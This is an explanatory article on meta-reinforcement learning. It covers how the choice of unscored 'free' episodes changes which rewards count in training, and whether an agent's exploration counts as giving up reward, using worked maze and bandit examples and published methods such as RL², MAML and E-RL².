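# How meta-reinforcement learning counts reward, and whether exploration looks costly

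## What does a meta-RL agent learn, and which rewards count in its training?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives the next state and a number called the reward. An episode is a run of these steps from a starting state to an end, and its return is the total reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy, usually by changing the weights of a neural network, to raise the expected return.

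Standard reinforcement learning is slow. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) estimated that an agent needs tens of thousands of episodes to master one Atari game, which is close to 40 days of continuous play, whereas a human player needed two hours. One explanation, given in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a standard model learns a single task from a large amount of task-specific data, while people draw on what they already know. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is an attempt to close that gap by training an agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn the next one.

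Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate meta-RL with a robot chef that must work in kitchens with different layouts. Training the robot from scratch in each home would take too long and might be dangerous, since an untrained robot acts more or less at random. Meta-RL would train it beforehand on a range of kitchens so that it could adapt to an unfamiliar one within a few meals. Beck and colleagues call the example aspirational, as actual robotic uses are narrower, mostly manipulation and locomotion.

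Whoever trains the robot has to decide whether the first meals in a new kitchen count towards its score. The choice matters for the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that capable agents will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including information, whatever their final goals. If the first meals count, a robot that serves dinner late because it searched the cupboards first has given up reward for information, so it seems to treat information as a means, as the thesis predicts. If they don't count, the robot loses no reward in training by searching, so an observer can't point to lost reward as a sign that it treats information this way.

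### Tasks, trials and the two loops

A task is one environment with its own hidden properties. Formally, it is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from state to state (the dynamics), a distribution of starting states, and a reward function. Tasks come from a task distribution and usually share their states and actions but differ in their rewards, dynamics or starting states. For the robot chef, a task is one kitchen, and the distribution covers the kitchens that customers might own. The robot isn't told which kitchen it is in. Liu's lecture notes, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use this to distinguish meta-RL from multi-task RL. A multi-task agent receives a description of its task, while a meta-RL agent has to infer the task from a small amount of experience.

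A trial is all the episodes that the agent gets in one task. For example, if a robot cooks dinner in the same kitchen on four evenings, each dinner is an episode and the four together are a trial. The robot starts every evening at its charging point, but the pans stay in the same cupboard. After the fourth evening, the trial ends and the training procedure draws another kitchen.

Learning then happens at two speeds. In the inner loop, the agent adapts within a trial, as the robot does when it gets to know a kitchen. The outer loop changes the agent's weights over many trials so that it adapts better. In RL², the method of Duan and colleagues, the inner loop is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. At each step the network takes in the environment's current state, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode.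 Its internal state persists across the episodes of a trial and resets between trials. If the robot finds the salt on the first evening, the internal state can still hold the salt's location on the second, without any change to the weights. The outer loop is an ordinary RL algorithm that treats the entire trial as one long episode. The method is called RL² because a slow RL algorithm trains a fast one.

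The architecture alone does not make an agent a meta-learner. Liu notes that a recurrent policy for a single environment can look much the same but use its memory only for something like estimating velocity. An agent trained over many tasks learns to use its memory to track which task it is probably in. A trial can then be seen as a decision problem in which the task's identity is hidden. The reward function is part of what is hidden, so the agent needs its past rewards as input. Without them, the robot might be unable to tell a household that likes chilli from one that does not.

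### The objective

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, the earlier edition of the tutorial, define the quantity that the outer loop maximises. In slightly simpler notation it is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\dots,\tau_{H-1}\,\mid\, M,\,f_\theta}\Big[\,\sum_{h=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_h)\Big],\qquad G(\tau_h)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t .$$

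In the formula, $\tau_h$ is episode number $h$ of a trial, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of that episode, which ends at step $T$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, and $G(\tau_h)$ is the episode's discounted return. $H$ is the number of episodes in the trial, and $K$, the shot, is the index of the first episode whose return enters the sum. Episodes are numbered from zero, so the last one is $H-1$. With $H=4$ and $K=1$, the first dinner is left out of the sum and the other three count. An episode that is left out is called a free episode.

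$M$ is one task, which training draws from the task distribution $p(M)$. The inner loop, $f_\theta$, is a function that takes the experience so far and returns an adapted policy. $\theta$ is whatever the outer loop can change, which in RL² is the network's weights. The inner expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness within a trial, and the outer one averages over tasks. The outer loop thus searches for the learning procedure that earns the most reward, on average over kitchens, from dinner $K$ to the end of the trial.

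An example with invented numbers and no discounting shows how $K$ can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose the robot can spend its first evening searching every cupboard, which earns 0 that evening and 7 on each later one. Or it can cook at once with whatever it finds, which earns 5 on each of the first two evenings and 6 on each later one. Over four evenings the search earns 21 and cooking at once earns 22, so with $K=0$ training favours cooking at once. With $K=1$ the first evening is left out of the sum, the totals become 21 and 17, and training favours the search. Lengthening the trial to six evenings also makes training favour the search, by 35 to 34, even with $K=0$.

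With $K=0$, the rewards an agent collects while learning count towards its total. Duan and colleagues note that maximising this total is equivalent to minimising cumulative pseudo-regret, roughly the expected shortfall against an agent that chose the best behaviour from the start. The Bayes-optimal policy does this as well as possible. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a policy that acts on the current state and a belief, which is a probability distribution over the tasks the agent might be in, updated after every step by Bayes' rule. The policy explores only as much as exploring raises the expected return in the remaining time. For example, a robot following it would leave a cupboard shut if nothing inside could improve a dinner. The policy can be computed exactly only for the smallest problems, so in practice training yields approximations to it.

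When $K$ is above 0, the agent's performance in the first $K$ episodes does not affect its score. Beck and colleagues observe that exploring is therefore always optimal in those episodes, and that not counting them also encourages more risk-taking. How much the agent should explore afterwards depends on $H-K$, the number of episodes that count. If one uncounted evening is too short to search the house, the robot may have to continue on the second evening, when time spent searching lowers its score. The Bayes-optimal policy for a given $K$ is the best policy when the rewards of the first $K$ episodes are set to zero.

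Beck and colleagues expect the robot chef to behave differently depending on whether it trains with free episodes. With them, the best behaviour may be to search all the drawers and the pantry before cooking anything. Without them, the robot may do better to look for utensils while a pot of water boils, and to settle for a worse knife if a better one would take too long to find. They add that heavier discounting strengthens this tendency to settle. This matters especially in RL², where the discount runs through the whole trial instead of restarting with each episode, so the fourth dinner counts for less than the first. The discount therefore shrinks the benefits of exploration, which come late.

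### What the main methods count

The table groups five well-known methods by which episodes count in their training objective. The entries for MAML, E-RL² and DREAM follow Beck and colleagues' account.

| Method | How the agent adapts within a trial | What the objective counts | Shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Memory of a recurrent network | Reward in all episodes | K = 0 |
| VariBAD | Learned belief about the task, which the policy takes as input | Reward in all episodes | K = 0 |
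| MAML | Gradient steps on the policy's own parameters | Reward after the last update | In the simplest case K = 1, H = 2 |
| E-RL² | Memory, as in RL² | Reward after the free episodes | K above 0 |
| DREAM | One policy explores, another uses what it found | Reward in the exploitation episodes | K above 0 |

Zintgraf and colleagues' VariBAD has the same objective as RL², but it also trains a second network to predict past and future states and rewards from the experience so far. This training forces the agent's memory to hold a usable belief about the task.

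MAML, short for Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, doesn't use a memory network. The agent plays an episode with its initial parameters, takes a gradient ascent step on that episode's return, and plays another episode with the new parameters. The outer loop then adjusts the initial parameters to increase the second episode's return. In the robot's case, the first dinner is used only to adjust the robot's parameters for the second.

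E-RL² is the same as RL² except that the outer loop sets the rewards of the first $K$ episodes to zero. Beck and colleagues say this can help when an easy immediate reward would otherwise draw the agent away from exploring, but it also leaves the outer loop with fewer rewards to learn from. DREAM goes further and gives the exploring policy its own reward. At each step, this reward is the improvement in the agent's estimate of the task, minus a constant. To compute it, the designer must know the true identity of each training task. An episode whose environment rewards are not counted can therefore still provide a training signal, including a penalty for every step.

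The two settings have no agreed names in the literature. Beck and colleagues call the setting "zero-shot" when $K=0$ and "few-shot" when there are free episodes. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, call these settings "cumulative-reward" and "final-episode-reward" meta-RL, and give the correspondence in a footnote. The match is loose, because counting only the final episode is the special case $K=H-1$, whereas MAML or DREAM may count several episodes. Liu uses "online" when the policy adapts from the first few steps and "episodic" when it first collects some episodes.

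"Few-shot" is the most confusing of these terms. Beck and colleagues also use it for any problem with a short trial, and they list RL² under that heading even though it has no free episodes. Norman and Clune's names avoid this ambiguity by describing the sum itself. Notation also varies between papers. In the VariBAD paper, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, while Norman and Clune use $k$ for the number of exploring episodes, which they choose after training.

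### Environment reward, scored reward and reported reward

$K$ is part of the training objective, so changing it doesn't change the kitchen. A burnt omelette on the first evening brings the same low reward whatever the value of $K$. The environment reward is the reward the environment emits. The scored reward is the part of it that the training objective counts. The reported reward is what researchers plot or tabulate when they evaluate the trained agent, and they may choose it for other reasons.

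An agent can learn from a reward even if that reward does not count in the outer loop's objective. In MAML, for example, the inner update is a gradient step on the return of an episode that the outer loop leaves out. An agent with a memory can likewise receive the rewards of unscored episodes as observations, so the robot may learn from an unscored dinner that this household dislikes garlic. The outer loop can also count a reward that the agent never sees. Beck and colleagues describe a setting in which a company fits its laboratory kitchens with expensive sensors that detect scratched counters and water damage. The readings make up the reward in training, but customers' homes have no such sensors, so the designers build an inner loop that never takes reward as input.

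Norman and Clune train their method, First-Explore, on one measure of reward and report another. The method trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. The return of the exploit episodes decides which episodes both policies learn to imitate: an exploring episode qualifies if the exploit policy afterwards beats its best return so far. The exploring policy's own reward does not affect that selection. After training, Norman and Clune try different numbers of exploring episodes, keep the number with the highest mean total, and report the cumulative reward of the whole sequence. Low returns during exploration therefore lower the reported figure, although training did not penalize the exploring policy for them. Zintgraf and colleagues train on the return of the whole trial and, for a small navigation problem, plot the average return of each of six episodes separately. A poor first episode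 on such a plot may come from an agent that was penalized for it in training or from one that was not, so readers need to know the training objective to tell which.

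## When does gathering information count as giving up reward?

A low return in the first episode means that the agent earned little there, but whether it gave up reward depends on what else it could have done. If the robot chef searches the cupboards on an evening when it has no ingredients to cook with, it gives up no reward by searching. The usual way to judge this is to compare the agent's action with the one that looked best for the moment.

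At any point in a trial, the agent's experience so far supports a belief $b$ about which task it is in. Let $\bar r(b,a)$ be the immediate reward that the agent can expect from action $a$, averaged over the possible tasks. The sacrifice of taking $a$ is then

$$\mathrm{sac}(b,a)=\max_{a'}\bar r(b,a')-\bar r(b,a).$$

The action that looks best has a sacrifice of zero, and any action that looks worse has a positive sacrifice. Luck doesn't affect the sacrifice, because the formula contains only expectations. If a robot serves the most popular dish it knows and the household hates it, the robot earns a low reward but sacrifices nothing. An action can be a single step or a plan for a whole episode. The episode is often the better unit, since a walk across the kitchen earns no reward until the robot arrives.

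An agent can gather information without giving up reward, as two test problems by Norman and Clune illustrate. One is a multi-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, called arms, each with a fixed average payoff that the agent may not know. The first arm always pays 0.5, and the averages of the other nine are drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0. An agent that tries an unknown arm first therefore gives up 0.5 on average. If the first arm pays 0 instead, the agent gives up nothing by trying the unknown arm and learns just as much. The other problem is a dark room with hidden objects, whose values lie anywhere between a lower limit $\rho$ and 2. With $\rho=-4$, an object is worth $-1$ on average, so standing still looks better than exploring. With $\rho=0$, an object is worth $+1$ on average, so exploring looks better even before counting the value of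 the information.

When some episodes are free, the size of a sacrifice also depends on whether the formula uses environment reward or scored reward. Let $w_h$ be 0 if episode $h$ is free and 1 if it counts. An action in episode $h$ that sacrifices $\mathrm{sac}(b,a)$ of environment reward sacrifices $w_h\,\mathrm{sac}(b,a)$ of scored reward. Every action in a free episode therefore has a scored sacrifice of zero, whether the robot searches the pantry, stands still or breaks the plates.

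### Why the optimal explorer gives up nothing

Beck and colleagues describe how to turn the search for the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected scored reward, into an ordinary planning problem. The method uses a new decision process, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, whose state combines the environment's state with the agent's current belief about the task. The task is hidden, but the agent knows its own belief, so nothing in the new state is hidden from it. Each action in this process changes both the situation in the environment and what the agent believes.

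Take a plan for one episode as the action, and suppose that every episode starts afresh, so that only the belief carries over. Without discounting, the value of a plan is

$$Q_h(b,a)=w_h\,\bar r(b,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(b')\mid b,a\big],\qquad V_h(b)=\max_a Q_h(b,a).$$

Here $b'$ is the belief after the episode, and $V_{h+1}(b')$ is the most the agent can expect to score from then on. After the last episode this value is zero. The Bayes-optimal policy picks the plan with the largest $Q$. Information matters only in the second term, where a better-informed belief allows better choices later, and the equation contains no bonus for curiosity.

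By this measure the Bayes-optimal policy never gives anything up, since no available plan has a higher $Q$ than the one it picks. A sacrifice appears only if an observer drops the second term and compares immediate rewards. The word therefore always describes a loss against a short-sighted agent, one that has the same belief but treats the current episode as its last. Let $g$ be the plan that such an agent would choose. The Bayes-optimal policy can prefer $a$ to $g$ only if

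$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(b')\mid b,a\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(b')\mid b,g\big]\;\ge\; w_h\,\mathrm{sac}(b,a).$$

The left side is how much more later scored reward the agent can expect from what it learns by choosing $a$ instead of $g$, and the right side is the immediate scored reward it gives up by doing so. In free episodes, where reward isn't scored, the right side is zero, so any positive gain on the left is enough to favor $a$. But making an episode free doesn't necessarily change the choice, because the gain may already have exceeded the reward the agent would give up if the episode were scored.

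### A maze with four episodes

A maze problem by Norman and Clune is simple enough to work through by hand. Each maze contains three goals. Each goal is independently either a treasure worth $+1$, with probability 0.3, or a trap worth $-1$, with probability 0.7. The agent can see where the goals are but can't tell treasures from traps without touching them. Only the first goal it touches in an episode counts, and touching none gives a reward of 0. The goals keep their values for all four episodes of a trial.

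A visit to an untried goal earns $0.3-0.7=-0.4$ on average. Staying away earns 0, so the visit gives up 0.4. If the goal turns out to be a treasure, the agent can return to it in each of the $n$ remaining episodes, which adds $0.3n$ on average. The total value of the visit is therefore $-0.4+0.3n$, which is positive only if at least two episodes remain.

With $K=0$, when every episode counts, the calculation goes as follows:

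- In the first episode, three more remain, so a visit is worth $-0.4+0.9=0.5$.
- In the second episode, a visit to another untried goal is worth $-0.4+0.6=0.2$. The agent needs it only if the first goal was a trap, which happens 70% of the time.
- In the third episode, a visit to the last untried goal is worth $-0.4+0.3=-0.1$, so the agent stays away.

The best policy's expected reward over the trial is therefore $0.5+0.7\times0.2=0.64$. Norman and Clune call this an upper bound because an agent may not always reach a goal in time, and the agents they trained scored below it.

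Counting the reward given up separately from the reward gained gives the same total. The policy always makes the first visit and makes the second in 70% of trials, so it gives up $0.4+0.28=0.68$ in expectation. Returning to treasures earns an expected $0.9+0.42=1.32$, and the difference is 0.64.

An agent that avoids the sacrifice in the first episode and then plays as well as possible expects only 0.2, the value of a visit with two episodes left. It avoids giving up 0.4 in the first episode but ends up 0.44 behind an agent that visits immediately. A fully short-sighted agent never visits any goal, because an untried goal looks bad in every episode, so it finishes with 0.

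Regret instead compares each policy with an agent that knows from the start which goals are treasures. At least one treasure exists in 65.7% of mazes, so this informed agent expects a total reward of 2.63 over four episodes. The short-sighted agent falls 2.63 short of that. The Bayes-optimal policy, which accepts sacrifices, falls only 1.99 short, so it has lower regret. No choice of actions can remove its remaining regret, which comes from not knowing the maze in advance.

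Whether a visit increases total reward also depends on how well the agent uses what it finds. The figure of 0.5 for the first visit assumes that the agent always returns to a treasure. If it returns only a fraction $q$ of the time, the visit adds $-0.4+0.9q$ on average, which is negative when $q$ is below about 0.44. Norman and Clune make the corresponding calculation for their dark rooms. With $\rho=-4$, the first encounter with an object gives an average reward of $-1$. A third of the objects have positive values, which average 1, so the agent needs more than three chances to return to make up for the first encounter. It has at most nine in a trial of ten episodes, so it must use more than a third of them correctly. An agent that is still bad at exploiting can therefore do better by avoiding unknown objects.

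### The same maze with free episodes

Norman and Clune do the maze calculation only for $K=0$. The figures below for $K=1$ to $K=3$ are not theirs, but use the same payoffs and assume perfect navigation.

With $K=1$, the first visit subtracts nothing from the score, so it is worth 0.9 instead of 0.5. The later visits are still worth 0.2 and $-0.1$, so the agent makes the same visits. Its expected scored total is $0.9+0.7\times0.2=1.04$.

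With $K=2$, only the last two episodes count. A treasure found before those episodes is worth 2, and the agent can try two goals without lowering its score. It finds a treasure with probability $1-0.7^2=0.51$, for a scored total of 1.02. A third visit would fall in a scored episode and still be worth $-0.1$, so the agent again stops after two.

With $K=3$, the third visit doesn't lower the score either, and it has a 30% chance of finding a treasure for the final episode. An agent that has found two traps therefore now tries the last goal. It enters the final episode with a known treasure in 65.7% of trials, and its scored total is 0.657.

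| Shot | Most untried goals visited | Scored total | Environment reward | Sacrifice of environment reward | Sacrifice of scored reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| K = 1 | 2 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| K = 2 | 2 | 1.02 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| K = 3 | 3 | 0.657 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0 |

The table assumes that the agent returns to any treasure it has found, even in free episodes. The scored totals can't be compared across the four agents because each covers a different set of episodes, but the environment reward can. It is the same for $K=0$, 1 and 2 because those agents act identically, although the scored sacrifice falls from 0.68 to 0. The environment reward drops only at $K=3$, where the extra visit loses 0.4 and gains 0.3 on average. That visit happens in 49% of trials, so the expected loss is about 0.05.

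Free episodes in this maze therefore keep the reward lost to exploring out of the count before they change how much the agent explores. An observer who didn't know $K$ could not tell $K=0$ from $K=2$ by the agents' visits. Even $K=3$ would look different only in trials where the first two goals were traps.

The assumption that the agent returns to treasures matters because a free episode gives it no reason to. With $K=3$, an agent could try all three goals in the first three episodes whatever it found. Its scored total would still be 0.657, but its environment reward would be $3\times(-0.4)+0.657=-0.54$. With $K=2$, an agent that found a treasure at once could sit out the second episode, which would lower its environment reward from 0.64 to 0.34 and leave its score unchanged. An agent may therefore lose some reward in free episodes without gaining any information.

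### Simple and cumulative regret

Bandit theory treats the two ways of counting reward as separate problems. Suppose an agent pulls arms for $n$ rounds and then recommends one arm for future use. Let $\mu^*$ be the average payoff of the best arm, $I_t$ the arm that the agent pulls in round $t$, and $J_n$ the arm that it recommends. The cumulative regret $R_n$ and the simple regret $r_n$ are

$$R_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\mu^*-\mu_{I_t}\big),\qquad r_n=\mu^*-\mu_{J_n}.$$

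Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall of every pull, while simple regret is the shortfall of the recommendation alone. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) defines simple regret as the shortfall of the last action and notes that poor earlier pulls add nothing to it, hence the name "pure exploration". If each episode is one pull, cumulative regret matches $K=0$, and simple regret defined this way matches $K=H-1$, where only the last episode counts.

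Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with two kinds of trial. In a medical trial for a severe disease, every round matters because a wrong treatment harms the patient. A cosmetics company that compares several formulas for a cream can test them before it sells anything, and it cares only about the product it finally markets. Its tests use up time and money but give up no reward. A free episode is similar, since it uses up one of a limited number of chances to learn.

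Their main theorem shows that the two aims can conflict. Suppose that a strategy keeps its expected cumulative regret below a constant times some function $\varepsilon(n)$, whatever the arms. Then for any set of at least three arms that pay either 0 or 1, with distinct success rates below 1, some ordering of the arms gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,r_n\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and $D$ is a constant that depends on the arms. The tighter the limit on cumulative regret, the higher this floor under simple regret. The best possible growth rate for cumulative regret is logarithmic. An agent that achieves it can reduce its simple regret only as fast as some power of $1/n$. An agent that simply pulls all arms equally often and recommends the one with the best average reduces its simple regret exponentially fast.

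An agent with low cumulative regret pulls bad-looking arms very rarely, and a good arm can look bad by chance. An arm that gives a reward half the time will give none in seven pulls about once in 128 attempts. If the agent then abandons that arm, it may never discover the mistake. Seventy pulls without a reward would be practically impossible, but an agent that pulled every arm that many times would collect a lot of poor rewards. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) concludes that minimizing simple regret requires different algorithms. It describes Successive Rejects, which works in phases and drops the worst-looking arm after each. The algorithm's simple regret falls exponentially, though more slowly when many arms are almost as good as the best.

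The theorem may make the conflict look wider than it is. An agent can recommend each arm with a probability equal to its share of the pulls, which makes its expected simple regret exactly its expected cumulative regret divided by $n$. Low cumulative regret thus guarantees a fairly good recommendation, even if other strategies would eventually find a better one. Bubeck and colleagues also stress that the theorem describes large $n$. For moderate $n$, UCB, a strategy designed to keep cumulative regret low, can have lower simple regret than equal pulling. UCB pulls the arm with the highest plausible average, so when there are many arms it soon concentrates on the promising ones, while equal pulling wastes rounds on the rest. In their simulations with 20 arms, UCB had the lower simple regret at moderate $n$. Equal pulling never overtook it in the plotted range, because by the time it would, both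 regrets are usually too small for a computer to measure.

Trials in meta-RL are often short, so the large-$n$ result may have little bearing on them. The theorem also concerns guarantees that hold for any set of arms, while a meta-RL agent maximises an average over the tasks it trained on. The theorem therefore shows that an agent trained with free episodes may need to explore differently, but not that it will in a particular trial. In the maze, three free episodes changed the visits, but one or two did not.

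### When the agent doesn't know what reward it will need

In free episodes, rewards don't count toward the objective, but the agent can still observe them. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study a more extreme case in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent first explores an environment without receiving any reward. It then gets a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the data it already has. In the kitchen example, the robot would learn where everything is before being told whether it will cook, clean or take inventory.

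Their algorithm explores using invented rewards. For each state and each step of an episode, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and runs a standard regret-minimising method to find policies that get there. It then gathers data by picking among all these policies at random. The algorithm can neglect states that are almost impossible to reach under any policy, since they hardly affect any policy's total reward. Every other state appears in the data with a probability not too far below the highest that any policy could achieve.

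Preparing for every possible reward function can take many more episodes than preparing for one. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $L$ the number of steps in an episode, and $\epsilon$ the shortfall from the optimum that the designer will tolerate. Jin and colleagues prove that an explorer preparing for every reward function needs on the order of $S^2AL^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case, compared with $SAL^2/\epsilon^2$ when it can aim at one given reward function. In an environment with 100 states, that is roughly 100 times as many episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. The extra factor comes from having to prepare for every reward function, not from the absence of reward observations as such. Jin and colleagues note that an agent that has visited all the important states and actions often enough could have learned their rewards on the way.

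Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, compare reward-free exploration with best-policy identification, in which the agent observes rewards while it explores but only its final policy matters. Best-policy identification is the closest match to final-episode meta-RL. When the required precision is high, it needs only about $SAL^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, without the extra factor of $S$. An agent can reach that figure by running a method that minimises cumulative regret and then picking at random one of the policies it used, much as in the bandit case. When the allowed probability of failure is very small, the best known upper bounds for the two problems are the same, and Kaufmann and colleagues leave open whether they are equally hard in that case.

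Later work suggests that the gap is smaller in some settings. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), newer algorithms reduced the dependence on episode length but kept the $S^2$ term. When the agent must prepare for only $N$ possible reward functions, the bound the paper cites has $\log N$ in place of the extra factor of $S$. A meta-RL agent is in a similar position, because its task distribution limits the rewards it might face. The gap may also depend on the kind of environment. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) makes the claim in its title for linear Markov decision processes, whose dynamics and rewards are linear in known features.

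Rewards can guide an agent's exploration even when the agent doesn't have to collect them. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated agents that started in the middle of a chain of 31 states, with a single reward at the right end. An agent that saw no rewards explored the whole chain, while one that saw them but only had to output a good policy at the end concentrated on the right-hand side, where the best policy was likely to lead. The second agent needed far fewer samples to reach a given precision. An agent that earns a high return in a free episode may likewise be exploring efficiently, so the high return doesn't show that the episode counted.

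## What do agents do when the exploration phase is not scored?

An agent can explore in an unscored episode without lowering its score, but it learns to explore only if training credits its early actions for later reward. MAML leaves out most of that credit, even though its first batch of episodes is unscored.

*Guided Meta-Policy Search* (2019) describes how a MAML agent collects one batch of episodes with its initial parameters $\theta$ and, after an update, another with the new parameters $\theta'$. The update is a policy gradient step, which raises an action's probability more when a higher return followed it.

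Changing $\theta$ affects the later batch in two ways. It moves the starting point of the update, and it changes what the agent does in the early batch, which changes the data the update uses. An analysis by Rothfuss and colleagues splits the gradient of the objective into one term for each effect. Drawing on that analysis, Gurumurthy, Kumar and Sycara (2019) write in *MAME* that MAML in practice uses the starting-point term and ignores the data-gathering term. The resulting policy adapts quickly when it has useful data but has not learned to collect them. A robot chef trained this way might make good use of a well-stocked cupboard it happened to open, without becoming more likely to open cupboards.

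The term that MAML ignores is

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{pre}}=\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\,\big(g_{\text{in}}\cdot g_{\text{out}}\big),$$

$$g_{\text{in}}=R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau),\qquad g_{\text{out}}=R(\tau')\,\nabla_{\theta'}\log\pi_{\theta'}(\tau').$$

Here $\tau$ is an early episode, $\tau'$ a later one, $R$ the return, and $\alpha$ the size of the update step. The early episode moves the parameters in the direction $g_{\text{in}}$, and $g_{\text{out}}$ is the direction that would raise the later return. Their product is positive when they point in similar directions, so the term makes early episodes more likely if they lead to helpful updates.

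The outer loop doesn't count the return of the early episode, but that return still appears in $g_{\text{in}}$, because the update is itself a policy gradient step. In this plain form, an early episode with a return of zero leaves the parameters unchanged, so the robot learns nothing from it, however much it saw in the cupboards.

### E-MAML adds the missing credit

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, put the credit back in a simpler way. They treat the later return as something that depends on the early episode as well as on $\theta$. Over $N$ sampled pairs of episodes, the estimated gradient then becomes

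$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(\tau'_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta'}(\tau'_i)\;+\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(\tau'_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i).$$

The sum on the left is ordinary MAML. The sum on the right makes each early episode more likely in proportion to the return of the episode after the update. If a robot's first dinner earns 2 and its second earns 8, this added term weights the actions of the first dinner by 8, not 2.

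Stadie and colleagues called the algorithm E-MAML because they expected the added term to make the early policy explore more, but they cautioned that "the validity of this interpretation remains an open question". The caution is reasonable because the term favours any early episode that tends to precede a good later one, whether or not it gathers information. For example, an early episode could help by producing an update that does little harm to a policy that already works in most kitchens. Stadie and colleagues add that when the agent takes several update steps, some of the exploration may come from the updates and not from the initial policy.

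Gurumurthy and colleagues describe another problem with using one policy both to explore and to exploit. In their example, a goal lies somewhere on a semicircle and the agent gets a reward only near it. The best policy at first is to roam the semicircle, and the best policy later is to go straight to the goal. One or a few gradient steps may not be enough to turn the first policy into the second. Their method, MAME, therefore trains a separate exploration policy, as DREAM and First-Explore do. It also replaces the policy gradient step within the trial with a prediction problem, such as predicting the task's rewards, so the update no longer has to turn an exploring policy into an exploiting one.

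### How E-RL² sets early rewards to zero

Stadie and colleagues made a similar change to RL², though they describe the result, E-RL², as less principled than E-MAML. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The procedure draws a task and runs $k$ episodes in it, of which $p$ are for exploring and $k-p$ for exploiting.
2. In every episode, the recurrent network receives the same inputs as in RL², including the actual reward.
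3. After the trial, the procedure computes a return for each step by adding up the rewards from that step onwards, with the rewards of exploring episodes set to zero.
4. A policy gradient step uses these altered returns to change the network's weights.

The return for step $i$ of a trial that ends at step $n$ is

$$R_i=\sum_{j=i}^{n}\gamma^{j}\,r_j\,\chi_j,$$

where the indicator $\chi_j$ is 0 if step $j$ belongs to an exploring episode and 1 otherwise. A low reward on a free evening therefore doesn't reduce the return of any action, though the robot can still learn from it. The sum for a step on the free evening still runs to the end of the trial, so a useful discovery gets credit for the better dinners that follow.

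### Krazy World and the mazes

Stadie and colleagues tested these methods in Krazy World, a family of grid worlds with eight kinds of tile. Goal tiles give a reward of $+1$, and a world can contain several. Other tiles kill the agent, block its way, make it slide, teleport it, restore its energy or open only with a key. Tile colours and the effects of the controls can change between worlds, so the agent has to find out again which tiles are goals and which kill it. Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, averaged 1.2 per world after 5 million steps of training in each, compared with a human score of 2.7.

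Stadie and colleagues collected training data in 32 worlds at a time and tested the agents on 64 others. In each test world, RL² and E-RL² played three exploratory episodes, and the learning curves show their scores from the fourth and fifth episodes. MAML and E-MAML took one policy gradient step instead. The researchers ran the whole process 64 times and averaged the results.

E-MAML improved fastest over the first 10 million training steps. E-RL² overtook it at around 14 million and finished with the best score. MAML eventually did about as well as E-MAML but took much longer. RL² scored poorly and its results varied widely. In its runs, the researchers saw the agent find one goal tile and then stop exploring. They also counted the kinds of tile each agent visited, its deaths and the goals it reached. E-MAML was the most consistent at checking every kind of tile, and RL² tended to reach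 fewer goals.

The mazes were 20 by 20 squares, with a penalty for hitting a wall. E-RL² solved many of them, RL² and E-MAML occasionally solved one, and MAML did worst. Stadie and colleagues suspect that a recurrent network's memory matters more in a maze, but the networks with memory were much slower to discover the wall penalty and did worse early in training.

These scores leave out the reward agents give up while exploring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RL² finds a goal at once and earns 1 in each of five episodes, while E-RL² earns nothing in the first three and 2 in each of the last two. The learning curve would show 1 for RL² and 2 for E-RL², although RL² earned 5 in total and E-RL² only 4. RL² trains on all the rewards, so the curve measures only part of what it learned to maximise. The researchers also measured how much each agent improved after its initial performance and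 treated a large gap as a good sign, although an agent can widen that gap by doing worse at the start.

RL² stopped exploring after one goal, but this doesn't show that more exploration would have lowered its total reward. An extra goal found in the first episode could be rewarded again in each of the next four, so stopping at one may have lowered the total. Beck and colleagues' explanation, that an easy immediate reward can draw an agent away from exploring during training, fits this behaviour. The comparison shows that zeroing the early rewards can help training find a better explorer, but not that the best possible agent would have explored less with those rewards counted.

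### Free exploration can still fail

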